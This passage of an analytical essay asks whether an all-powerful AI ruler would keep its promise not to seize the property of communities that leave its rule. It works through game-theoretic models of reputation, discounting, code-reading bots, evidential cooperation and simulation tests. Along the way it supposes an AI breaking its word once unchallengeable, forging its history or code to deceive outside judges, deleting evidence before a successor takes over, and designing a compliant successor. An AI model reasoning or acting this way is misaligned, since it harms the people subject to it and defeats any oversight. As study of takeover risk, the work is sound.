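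A singleton would pass this test easily, but the danger of revolt would not restrain it. It does not have to survive a revolt to enjoy what it seizes, so cheating is worth the full 100. Even if the singleton is perfectly patient, the earlier threshold of 0.943 then applies to the yearly chance that its dealings continue.

### Which reputation would a singleton want?

A reputation that benefits a ruler may not benefit its subjects. Suppose a community pays the ruler 10 a year while it stays, but would bring the ruler only 6 a year through trade after leaving. The ruler may then prefer people to think it robs everyone who leaves. A slight suspicion that it is cruel by nature could be enough to keep them from leaving, and as long as that worked, the ruler would not have to rob anyone. Luo's model offers an explanation of why stronger or more patient regimes are more likely to be cruel, even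 when cruelty harms them.

If an enforcer can supply itself with everything it would lose when people leave, it has no reason to care what they think, even if they are 99 per cent sure that it is honest.

Even if the enforcer needs the communities' trade, it can gain more from one large seizure than from all later trade when property is about to move out of its reach. Suppose that endless trade is worth 294 to the enforcer, as it was with a discount factor of 0.98. The enforcer lets ten communities leave with property worth 20 each, and an eleventh prepares to leave with 400. An opportunist would let the first ten go, because 20 is less than 294, but would seize the 400. The eleventh community therefore learns nothing from the first ten departures, and should trust the enforcer only if it already thought the enforcer was very likely to be honest by nature.

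Trading partners could have their own reputation for refusing to give in. Kreps and Wilson also study a contest in which each side suspects that the other might never yield. Both sides lose something in each year of conflict, and the side that gives in gets nothing from then on. Suppose the enforcer would gain ten times as much in each year after its partners give in as it loses in each year of a boycott, while for its partners a year's gain from winning would equal a year's loss. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the enforcer is truly stubborn, the two sides are evenly matched only if the enforcer sees about a 63 per cent chance that its partners are. If it sees a 5 per cent chance, the partners give in at the start with a probability of about 92 per cent. A boycott that barely hurts the enforcer is therefore hard to sustain, even if some of its partners really would never yield.

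### If people can find out what the ruler is

People can only guess at a king's character, but the designers of an artificial enforcer might be able to inspect its character, or might already know what it wants. If they found it was a commitment type and could convince everyone else, people could trust it without first seeing how it behaved.

The effect of discovering that the enforcer is an opportunist would depend on who knew. Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's point that a reputation can survive even if every competitor knows the truth, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. Each community might privately know that the enforcer is an opportunist but still expect it to behave well to impress the rest. A public announcement would destroy the reputation by removing that uncertainty. Trust would then collapse at once if everyone knew when their dealings with the enforcer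 would end. If there were no known end, the threat of lost trade could still restrain the enforcer, as in Pei's case of a seller whose cost everyone knows.

An imperfect test could also do harm. Suppose an honest enforcer always passes and an opportunist passes one time in ten. If the prior probability that the enforcer is honest is 1 per cent, there is an 89 per cent chance that it fails and everyone learns it is an opportunist. If it passes, belief in its honesty rises to about 9 per cent, which sustains trust until the last four rounds instead of the last seven. With 60 communities still to come, an untested opportunist would treat the first 53 honestly, but none would deal with an opportunist that had failed the test.

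Those 53 communities would be better off without the test, provided that their property was out of the enforcer's reach before the final rounds.

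## What would an all-powerful AI lose at home by breaking its word?

No AI rules the world today, and several companies have systems of comparable ability, so an all-powerful AI enforcer is only a possible future. Medieval cities depended on foreign merchants, and Philip II depended on bankers in Genoa, but an AI that ruled the world would have no foreigners to please. Unless somebody beyond its reach could punish it, only the people and machines it already ruled could make it lose anything by seizing the leavers' property.

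Writers on AI disagree about how much an all-powerful AI would lose at home by breaking its word. Most ask whether powerful AIs would rob or kill humans in general. Some of their arguments are weaker when applied to people who leave, because an enforcer can rob only them and go on treating everyone else well.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) argues that people should let AIs earn wages and own property, because an AI with savings would have something to lose in a revolt. If a group of AIs seized everything humans owned, every other AI would wonder whether it might be next. There would also be less to buy, because few would work or invest if others might take the proceeds. Assadi cites *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), an essay in which the economist Robin Hanson puts more trust in a shared law than in giving robots the right values.

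Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could take it, since they have the votes to amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. The arithmetic supports this, since a trillion dollars is only about $3,000 for each person in the other states, and a small fall in the value of everything else they own would wipe out that gain.

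Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks tried to seize almost everything, nationalising industry without compensation and requisitioning food from the peasants. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi told the podcast host Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The civil war must explain part of this. But the Bolsheviks retreated from these policies within a few years, even though no court could have made them. They faced revolts, which a singleton could put down. They also needed food that peasants had little reason to grow, and force could not easily solve that problem.

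In Assadi's picture, humans could live on income from land and shares without doing any useful work, and robbing them would still alarm every other owner. Filan doubted this, because AIs that still worked would have little reason to worry if AIs robbed only owners who produced nothing. Assadi replied that the AIs working today will be obsolete one day, and that an older model that has saved for that day would be foolish to help establish a rule that owners who produce nothing may be robbed.

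Filan then supposed that the most capable AIs did 60 per cent of the work and never expected to become obsolete, while weaker AIs did the other 40 per cent. Assadi thought that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might respond with a "general strike", or at least demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi answered that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so anyone who destroyed them would have to build more. But the strongest AIs could design the replacements never to strike, which weakens this reply.

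Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that nobody considers a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. They add that AIs might not need to judge one another by past conduct, because they might be able to inspect one another's minds. Assadi doubts this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and if two AIs jointly built a third to police an agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it.

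Even if Assadi is right about AIs and humans in general, the leavers are easy to single out. Residents who don't plan to leave may see the seizure as a penalty for quitting and feel safe. The enforcer could encourage this view by leaving everyone else's property alone. Assadi's argument applies to the leavers only if other owners see them as owners like themselves.

Assadi also makes an exception for a single dominant AI. Property rights help many parties coordinate, and in his words, "if there is one agent that matters, there are no coordination problems." An AI that could defeat everyone and quickly build whatever it needed would have no practical reason to refrain from stealing everything.

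He thinks this case is unlikely. In the usual story, an AI improves its own software so quickly that it leaves everybody else behind, and he puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. But a singleton could arise in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AIs might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, and a government could also use AI to make its own rule permanent.

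Assadi's exception combines two conditions, having nobody left to fear and not needing people's work, but an AI could meet the first without the second. It might be strong enough to crush any revolt but still need people to run its mines, laboratories and power stations. Such an AI would have no equals to coordinate with, but it would lose something if the people it ruled stopped investing. His exception applies fully only to a singleton that is also self-sufficient.

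### When trade is worth more than war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep the peace because the AIs want to keep trading with humans. They begin with a game in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so a human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
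|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 for each side | 5,000 for AIs, nothing for humans |
| AIs leave humans alone | Nothing for AIs, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 for each side |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans might then trade computing time to an AI for a new vaccine. Each trade is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

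This calculation ignores discounting. If we include it, the discount factor from one trade to the next must be at least 0.9994. That allows an AI to discount the future by about 24 per cent a year if it trades daily, but by only 0.06 per cent if it trades once a year, so the case for peace depends on frequent trade.

The 1,667 trades also have to be future ones, because an attacker keeps what it earned from past trades. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result holds only if the game has no set end. Salib went further in an earlier interview, Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that if both sides could see that trade would stop being worthwhile on some date in the near future, they would expect war then and so start it now.

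Another difficulty is that Salib and Goldstein keep the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000 while trade makes both sides richer. If humans saved everything they earned, after 1,667 trades an attacker could take another 5,000 from them. Peace would then depend on more future trade than it did at the start.

Salib and Goldstein intend their model for AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which couldn't reliably overpower humanity. War between humans and such an AI is a gamble. If it would destroy a fifth of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. A singleton has already won and could take what it wanted with almost no loss. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, likewise excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than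 humans, comparing the case to people stepping on ant-hills.

A singleton has only the value of trade left to weigh against seizure. Salib and Goldstein think this value could last much longer than people expect. They imagine a tax lawyer who bills clients 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge 300 dollars. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything might still pay them to look after its servers, so that it could use its own computing power for something more valuable.

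Whether an all-powerful AI would gain by hiring humans depends on what it is short of. Humans can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But they need energy, and an AI short of energy might prefer not to keep them alive. Filan added that wages could be too low to live on, and that explaining a task to a human might take the AI more effort than the work was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen.

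Even if a singleton wanted human work, it might not have to pay for it. It could order people to look after its servers and punish them if they refused, which the lawyer cannot do to the accountant. The argument is stronger for work such as research, which is hard to command because nobody can tell whether a person is really trying. A singleton would therefore have more reason to care about its reputation among inventors than among cleaners.

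Salib pointed out to Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. This is some evidence that a strong power can see more profit in trade than in conquest. But the United States also has rivals, allies, voters and courts, so we can't tell how it would behave without them.

### Can reputation do the work of law?

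Filan asked Salib whether a good reputation might be enough without legal rights, since buyers rarely sue over a small purchase. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in today's economy, but thought that it builds on law. He asked Filan to imagine Apple with no way to enforce a large contract and no right to complain if somebody emptied its bank accounts. Apple might still do some business, but according to Salib, systems that run on reputation alone tend to be small, close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly.

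A singleton fits part of this description, since its subjects deal with the same enforcer all their lives. But neighbours in a village can usually hurt each other about equally. The enforcer's subjects cannot match its power to hurt them, and they cannot switch to another enforcer.

Law can't easily fill the gap. Salib and Goldstein explain that humans and AIs could not just sign a contract not to destroy each other, because breaking it would leave no court in which to sue. They rely instead on small contracts, which courts can easily enforce. The promise to the leavers has a similar weakness, because although the courts would still exist after a seizure, the enforcer would control them.

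Salib and Goldstein think law can affect a government's behaviour even when nobody can force it to obey. By default, judges, police and soldiers follow the law as it stands, because each expects the others to do the same. Changing those expectations takes time and coordination. So if the enforcer relied on human officials and its promise was part of the law, those officials might resist an order to rob the leavers. But if the enforcer could change the law first, they might well carry out the order because it would then be legal.

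### A promise made to people who cannot check it

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that humans could still shut down. The AI promises that if humans let it become superintelligent, it will use a large share of the universe's resources to give them a wonderful future. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should refuse because the AI would not keep its word.

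Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to lack anything like human honour. People sometimes keep promises even when they gain nothing by it, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as a shortcut of evolution. A good reputation brings benefits only in the distant future, and natural selection had trouble producing genes that made people keep their word only when their reputation was at stake. It was easier to give them a general dislike of cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would lead to the same shortcut, because it is a different process.

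They also see no practical reason for the AI to keep the deal. Once it was superintelligent, humans could not punish it, and it would have better uses for the resources.

The AI might sincerely mean to keep its promise, but humans could not tell whether it would still feel bound after becoming far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to a buyer who is offered a used car for 8,000 dollars. The car is worth 10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car has at least an 80 per cent chance of working, and the seller's assurances do not help if a dishonest seller would give the same ones.

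An AI might behave differently towards anyone who could check whether it would keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work at their research institute on a simple program called FairBot, which can read another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. So two AIs that understood each other's minds might be able to trust each other, but humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to have that protection.

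Their argument is strongest when the AI makes its promise before winning power and breaks it afterwards. If the enforcer instead makes its promise to the leavers after it has won, it presumably wants something from being believed, perhaps that people will go on building and investing. An AI that had no use for their trust would not need to promise them anything, so the promise is a sign that the enforcer still depends on people, though it may not always do so.

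Loss of trust can also restrain an AI that nobody can punish, if it needs engineers who would protect themselves by refusing to work for an AI they didn't trust. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a superintelligence would not need engineers. If so, the disagreement is about what such an AI could do for itself, which can't be settled by reasoning about promises.

Both sides appeal to the history of Native American treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares note that European powers drove some tribes off land that treaties had guaranteed them, once the tribes could no longer resist and the Europeans were, in effect, playing the last round of a game. Assadi argues that breaking such promises harmed the side that broke them. When President Andrew Jackson's administration removed the Cherokees and other tribes that had made treaties, other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously,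 and this worsened later wars.

Both accounts can be true, since breaking its treaties could have harmed the United States, but not enough to stop it. The tribes' distrust mattered mainly because it led to more fighting. Such fighting would hardly affect a singleton, so the same distrust would restrain it even less, unless the people who distrusted it also supplied something it needed.

### Who could respond to a seizure?

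Suppose the enforcer seizes the property of one community that has left. Three groups inside its order might respond: the people who stay, the people still deciding whether to leave, and the officials or separate AIs who carry out its commands.

The people who stay have the most to withhold, because together they do most of the work that the enforcer doesn't do itself. They could put less effort into their jobs, stop building things that take years to earn back their cost, and keep new inventions to themselves. Nobody would have to organise this the way medieval guilds had to organise a boycott, because each person would only be avoiding a loss of his own.

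Even a small response from residents could hurt the enforcer. Suppose, for illustration, that their work and investment are worth 200 a year to it. If the seizure makes them 3 per cent less productive, the enforcer loses 6 a year, as much as the leavers' trading partners took away in the original example. But if the enforcer has automated nine-tenths of what residents used to do, their contribution is worth only 20, and they would have to become 30 per cent less productive for it to lose the same amount.

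Residents may also not respond at all. Those who think of the leavers as deserters might approve of the seizure, and the enforcer could win over others by sharing some of what it took. In Assadi's example, Americans would hesitate to divide up Alaska because people in each state can imagine their own state being treated the same way. But residents who don't want to leave may find it harder to imagine themselves as leavers.

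People still deciding whether to leave have more reason to be alarmed, because they might want to rely on the same promise. They could avoid investing in whatever would be hardest to move or hide. A community might keep its wealth in skills and small equipment instead of building a large factory. It could also conceal its plans, making it harder for the enforcer to know what the community owned.

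But some of these people would stay, and an enforcer that earns more from a community at home than from trade after the community leaves would prefer that. The extra earnings could offset much of what the enforcer loses when frightened people invest less, so this group may restrain it the least.

Officials can refuse to obey, which can make the seizure harder or stop it. Human rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes, guard prisoners and move goods. If enough of those people refuse an order, the ruler gets nothing. A ruler who depends on others in this way might still count as a singleton, because Bostrom's definition does not require the highest agency to do everything itself.

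An AI might replace its officials with copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein note that if copies share the same goals and can coordinate, we should treat them as a single decision-maker. A million copies would then be no more of a check on the enforcer than one. But separate AIs with their own goals might run the enforcer's power grid, maintain its computers or guard its stores, and they could refuse to do so. Goldstein suggests that AIs might first learn to act together through small joint actions, such as strikes against companies that employ them.

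Separate AIs might also understand the enforcer better than humans could. If they could read its plans, they might learn in advance that it meant to rob the leavers. But they might not object, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, AIs may care how the enforcer treats AIs and not how it treats humans. Leavers would be safer if some AIs were leaving with them, because other AIs could then see the robbery as a threat to themselves.

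An enforcer that expects to stop needing its helpers has less reason to keep their trust. Goldstein argues more generally that bargains are hard to keep when one side's power is growing quickly, because both sides expect the stronger one to demand new terms later. Officials who expect the enforcer to replace them therefore have reason to use their influence while it still needs them.

### Why dependence matters more than patience

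In the original example, seizing the leavers' property brought the enforcer 100 once, and keeping its word preserved trade worth 6 a year. Real property often goes on producing income. So suppose instead, again only as an illustration, that the property yields 5 a year for ever, beginning in the year of the seizure. The 6 a year now stands for everything the enforcer would lose at home, beginning the year after. With d for the discount factor, the promise holds if

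6d/(1 − d) ≥ 5/(1 − d)

The two denominators cancel, so d must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. An enforcer that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year or less keeps its word.

Now suppose the enforcer would lose only 1 a year. The condition becomes d ≥ 5, which cannot hold because a discount factor is never above 1, so the enforcer seizes the property however patient it is. The table shows why by comparing what the property and the trade are worth to the enforcer today.

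| Discount factor | Seized property yielding 5 a year | Trade worth 6 a year | Trade worth 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 114 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 594 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 5,000 | 5,994 | 999 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the property is worth 100, the same as in the original example. A more patient enforcer places more value on future trade, but also on future income from the property. Enough patience could make a small loss of trade outweigh a single payment of 100, but it can't make that loss outweigh a lasting income.

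More generally, if the property yields y a year and the enforcer would lose c a year, the discount factor must be at least y/c. Patience can protect the leavers only if c is larger than y, meaning the enforcer needs other people's cooperation more than it needs the property. As with the defaulter who could save instead of borrowing, c includes only what the enforcer cannot replace.

The same change would weaken Salib and Goldstein's argument. In their model, an attack brings a single gain of 5,000, so trades worth 3 each eventually add up to more. If the attacker instead gained resources that yielded 4 in every round, trade would never catch up. The result would then depend on whether trade or conquest was worth more per round, however long the game lasted.

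An enforcer's promise can fail before the enforcer is fully self-sufficient. If it learns to replace a sixth of what it gets from others, its loss falls from 6 a year to 5, and no discount factor below 1 protects the leavers. A steadily improving AI might reach this point without any visible change in its behaviour or aims. Tracking how much of its power supply, repair work and research still depended on people or separate AIs would be more useful than watching how patient it seemed, which would give no warning.

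If officials might refuse an order, the enforcer may keep its promise even when the loss of trade alone would not make it do so. Suppose the enforcer would lose 4 a year in trade, which is less than the 5 it would gain. If there is an even chance that its officials refuse to seize the property, and it loses people's trust whether or not they refuse, its expected gain falls to 2.5 a year. A discount factor of 0.625 is then enough to protect the leavers. If it would lose only 1 a year in trade, the chance of refusal has to be above 80 per cent.

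Leavers could also make their property less useful to the enforcer. Assadi suggested that AIs facing seizure might destroy the data centre they live in, leaving nothing to steal. Filan replied that as computers became more valuable, their owners would spend more on making them hard to destroy. A threat to destroy property is most believable if the leavers can carry it out without killing themselves. They could wreck a factory, but probably not the only machine that supplies their air.

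A less drastic method is to own things that work well only with their owners' help. If a seized laboratory would yield only 0.5 a year without its staff, instead of 5 with them, trade worth 1 a year is enough to protect it from an enforcer with a discount factor of at least 0.5. The protection ends once the enforcer can run the laboratory itself.

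## Could anyone beyond its reach still judge such a power?

A singleton has no peers in its own domain, but it may have some elsewhere. In the note that defines the term, Bostrom says many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A singleton with nobody to fear today might therefore meet an equal later and want that equal to think well of it.

An outside audience restrains the enforcer only if it exists, learns of the seizure, objects to it and can respond in a way that matters. If p is the chance that all of this is true and S is the present value of what the enforcer would then lose, its expected loss is pS. If seizing the leavers' property would gain the enforcer 100 and lose it nothing at home, pS must be at least 100 to prevent the seizure. If the enforcer would also lose trade worth 19, pS only has to be at least 81.

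### Civilisations it might meet

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity probably shares the cosmos with a "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-wide civilisations, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilisations, but Bostrom thinks it far from certain that the part we can observe contains any.

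The host may have norms, as countries have the Geneva Conventions. A civilisation outside the host's control today may come under it later. The host could then trade with that civilisation and leave it some resources for its own purposes, or refuse to.

The meeting might be a very long way off. Suppose that the leavers' property yields 5 a year for ever, and that the enforcer sees a 1 per cent chance of meeting, in 1,000 years, a civilisation that would reward a clean record with b a year from then on. With d for the discount factor, the promise holds if

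0.01 × b × d¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 5

At a discount factor of 0.999, b must be at least about 1,360, rising to nearly 12 million at 0.99. Patience did little to help the leavers when the enforcer had almost nothing to lose at home, but it matters a great deal if the only possible penalty is centuries away.

The strangers would also have to find out what happened. The leavers could broadcast an account of the seizure, and nobody could call the signal back. But the enforcer could broadcast a different account, and after 1,000 years in charge of every archive it could show visitors any history it liked. Being able to forge its record weakens its reason to be honest, because visitors who cannot tell a clean record from a forged one have little reason to reward either.

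No one knows what the host would approve of. Bostrom lists several ways in which it might weigh its members' wishes, such as one vote per civilisation, one per unit of energy, or more votes for the powerful. The host might consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. Bostrom notes that if such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, they may prefer newcomers of the same kind. *What can we say about the cosmic host* discusses whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, and finds that it relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs would want.

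### Reading the ruler instead of its record

A stranger who could inspect how the enforcer makes decisions might not need to know its record. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma only once, after reading each other's code.

A program can protect itself by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but this is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other copy defect.

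FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will, can also cooperate with programs that are not copies of it. Nobody can cheat FairBot as long as the system of arithmetic it uses proves only true statements. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots do not get stuck waiting for each other. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", then according to the theorem it can also prove the statement itself.

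1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. Because of how the programs work, A is true if there is a proof of B, and B is true if there is a proof of A.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
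5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

This works even if each program searches only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium, so neither player would gain by switching to another program.

FairBots need neither a shared past nor the threat of later punishment to cooperate, so two of them will cooperate even when both know they will never meet again. An enforcer that could deal with its equals like this would not have to worry about cooperation failing in the last round.

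Barasz and colleagues warn that their setup is artificial. It requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the computations might take impossibly long. An enforcer could also send strangers a false copy of its code, just as it could send them a false history. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might keep its word only to those who can tell whether it will, like a used-car dealer who is honest only with mechanics. The leavers cannot read the enforcer's mind, so it might not keep its word to them.

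### Would the judge care about the leavers?

FairBot checks only how the other program will treat it, so it would cooperate with an enforcer that dealt fairly with it and robbed everyone else.

Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which is worse for the weak. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore takes advantage of any program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person with a cold does not owe the virus the favour of infecting friends just because it could have mutated into something worse and did not. They add that negotiating might make sense if the virus could predict what people would do and act accordingly, and that this applies much better to human beings. But the enforcer may see leavers who cannot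 respond to it rather as that person sees the virus.

A judge could make its cooperation depend on how the enforcer treats others. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with FairBot. Similarly, a program could cooperate only with enforcers that do not interfere with leavers. But TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects, is just as easy to write. Barasz and colleagues do not expect either bot to arise naturally.

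A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with the particular FairBot that JustBot checks. An enforcer might likewise protect the few communities that a judge was likely to examine and rob the others.

A civilisation that expected to be weaker than the enforcer might still care about the leavers for selfish reasons, since their treatment could be evidence of how the enforcer would treat it. But its weakness would also leave it with less to threaten the enforcer with. A civilisation as strong as the enforcer could regard the leavers' fate as irrelevant to its own.

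### Civilisations it will never meet

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that distant civilisations could influence one another's choices without any contact. He starts with a game for 20 people who all think alike. Each can give every other player 2 dollars or keep 5 dollars. If everyone gives, each gets 38 dollars, and if everyone keeps, each gets 5. A player's choice doesn't affect what the others do, but it is evidence of it, because they all reason the same way. Oesterheld concludes that each player should give. Many philosophers disagree, because a player who keeps the money ends up 5 dollars richer whatever the others do.

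In the version closest to the leavers' case, people stand in a long line, and each can either give 5 dollars to the next person or keep 2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to them, and nobody knows their own place in the line. A player who gives gets evidence that the person before them also gave. Oesterheld applies this to a civilisation that meets a much weaker one and could destroy it for its resources. If it spares the weaker civilisation, it has more reason to expect that stronger ones will spare it.

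An enforcer that reasoned like this would have a motive to leave the property alone even if nobody ever found out. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft* that other civilisations don't need to check whether they received help. Forging records wouldn't benefit the enforcer either, because its forgery would be evidence that others were faking their help too. But this motive is no longer a matter of reputation, since nobody's expectations depend on what the enforcer has done.

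How much the enforcer must stand to gain depends on how closely its choices match those of others. Suppose that leaving the property alone costs it 100, and that it hopes for help worth B from elsewhere. It should leave the property alone if

B > 100/(g − k)

where g is the chance of receiving help if it spares the leavers, and k is the chance if it robs them. If these are 80 and 20 per cent, B must be above 167. If they are 51 and 50 per cent, B must be above 10,000. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that even a very weak link to each civilisation could add up to a lot if there are enough of them.

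But *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents' decisions may be correlated mostly with those of others who share their values. The enforcer would then learn little from its own decisions about how agents with different values would treat it. Oesterheld also allows cooperators to exclude anyone who does not reason in this way, and an enforcer might put the leavers in that category.

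Cooperation can also collapse if people learn their places in the line. The first person has nobody above who could help them, so they keep the money. The second person foresees this and keeps the money too, and so on down the line, much as in the chain-store game. A singleton that became convinced it was the most powerful agent anywhere would be in the first person's position. It would have no reason of this kind to spare the leavers, unless it had committed itself before finding out.

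### The makers of a simulation

Some writers hope that a powerful AI will suspect it is in a simulation that tests its character. The idea goes back at least to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to an online forum in 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the argument to the AI itself. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity ever builds a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity should use some of its wealth to simulate many worlds in which an AI has just seized power. Any AI that spared the humans in its simulation would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that harmed them would get at most a server to run on.

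The makers of a simulation could watch everything directly, so the enforcer could not hide a seizure or forge its record. Suppose that it sees a probability p of being in a simulation whose makers would pay it R for leaving the leavers' property alone and nothing for taking it. In the real world the property is worth 100. In the simulation it is worth nothing, because the makers stop the test. The enforcer keeps its word if

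pR ≥ 100(1 − p)

| Probability of being in such a simulation | Reward needed to protect the property |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 900 |
| 1 per cent | 9,900 |
| 0.01 per cent | about 1 million |

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one corresponds to a reward of 1,000, which is enough if the probability is at least one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. He thinks the probability could be well above that, because a successful civilisation could run many simulations for every real world like ours.

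Nate Soares, whose objections Matolcsi discusses, is much less hopeful. If humanity would have needed 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed, the worlds where it did would be so rare that everything their inhabitants had could hardly buy a single star for the others. Matolcsi replies that the offer need only come from a civilisation roughly like ours, which may have had better odds. But an AI that spares people may also lose more than the property itself. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that delaying expansion into space by a year puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach.

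Other simulators might want something other than restraint. Suppose the enforcer sees a 3 per cent chance that it is in a simulation that rewards restraint and a 2 per cent chance that it is in one that rewards ruthlessness equally. The reward then has to be 9,500 to make restraint worthwhile, compared with about 3,200 if there were no ruthless simulators. If the two chances were equal, no reward would be large enough. Matolcsi doubts that many other kinds of simulator are as likely as a successful humanity.

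Even friendly simulators might overlook people who leave. Matolcsi mainly wants the AI to let humans live freely on Earth, and an enforcer could do that while robbing a community that had moved to Mars. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes a broader test, in which simulators reward a ruler for treating weaker agents in general kindly. Greene's *Termination Risks* considers simulators who might end a world because its inhabitants developed their own simulations or ran experiments to find out whether they were in one. A ruler that feared such simulators would avoid those experiments but could still rob anyone.

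The enforcer may also become convinced that nobody is watching. Matolcsi expects an AI to grow more confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, because simulators would be unlikely to build so large a world. If its estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation fell from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the reward needed would rise from 900 to about a million. He therefore requires the AI, before it is clever enough to investigate, to change its own goals so that it can never harm humans. The leavers would then depend on that change rather than on the AI's belief that it might be watched.

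*Karma Tests* suggests that even a ruler certain of its absolute power would have reason for doubt, because simulators could have edited its mind to make it wrongly believe this. It might then be taking a test, though it would have no way of knowing what behaviour would be rewarded. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, instead proposes that designers give AIs a worldview in which they live in a simulation under constant observation. He draws on forensic psychology, saying that similar beliefs reduce antisocial behaviour in psychopaths. But an AI able to rule the world might be better than its designers at judging whether the belief was true.

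### Its own successors

The enforcer may hand over power to a more advanced AI, or become so different that its later self is effectively another agent. Bostrom's possible members of the cosmic host include superintelligences that a civilisation creates later. A successor would be unusually well informed, because it could inherit the enforcer's memories. It could keep the old enforcer running and continue its projects, or shut it down.

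Suppose a successor will take over in ten years and would reward a clean record with resources worth 500. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, that reward is worth 299 to the enforcer now. A slightly more than one in three chance that the successor cares about the leavers would be enough to protect their property.

But the enforcer would probably design its successor. It could choose one that approved of the seizure, or delete the evidence before handing over power. A successor can judge independently only if the enforcer cannot fully control what it will value or know.

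The leavers also need every later version to keep the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a young AI can bind its mature self, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Each version might behave well to impress the next, but the last would have no successor to impress. If the enforcer can foresee which version will be the last, the chain-store reasoning applies again. An enforcer that never expects to change or be replaced is already the last version.
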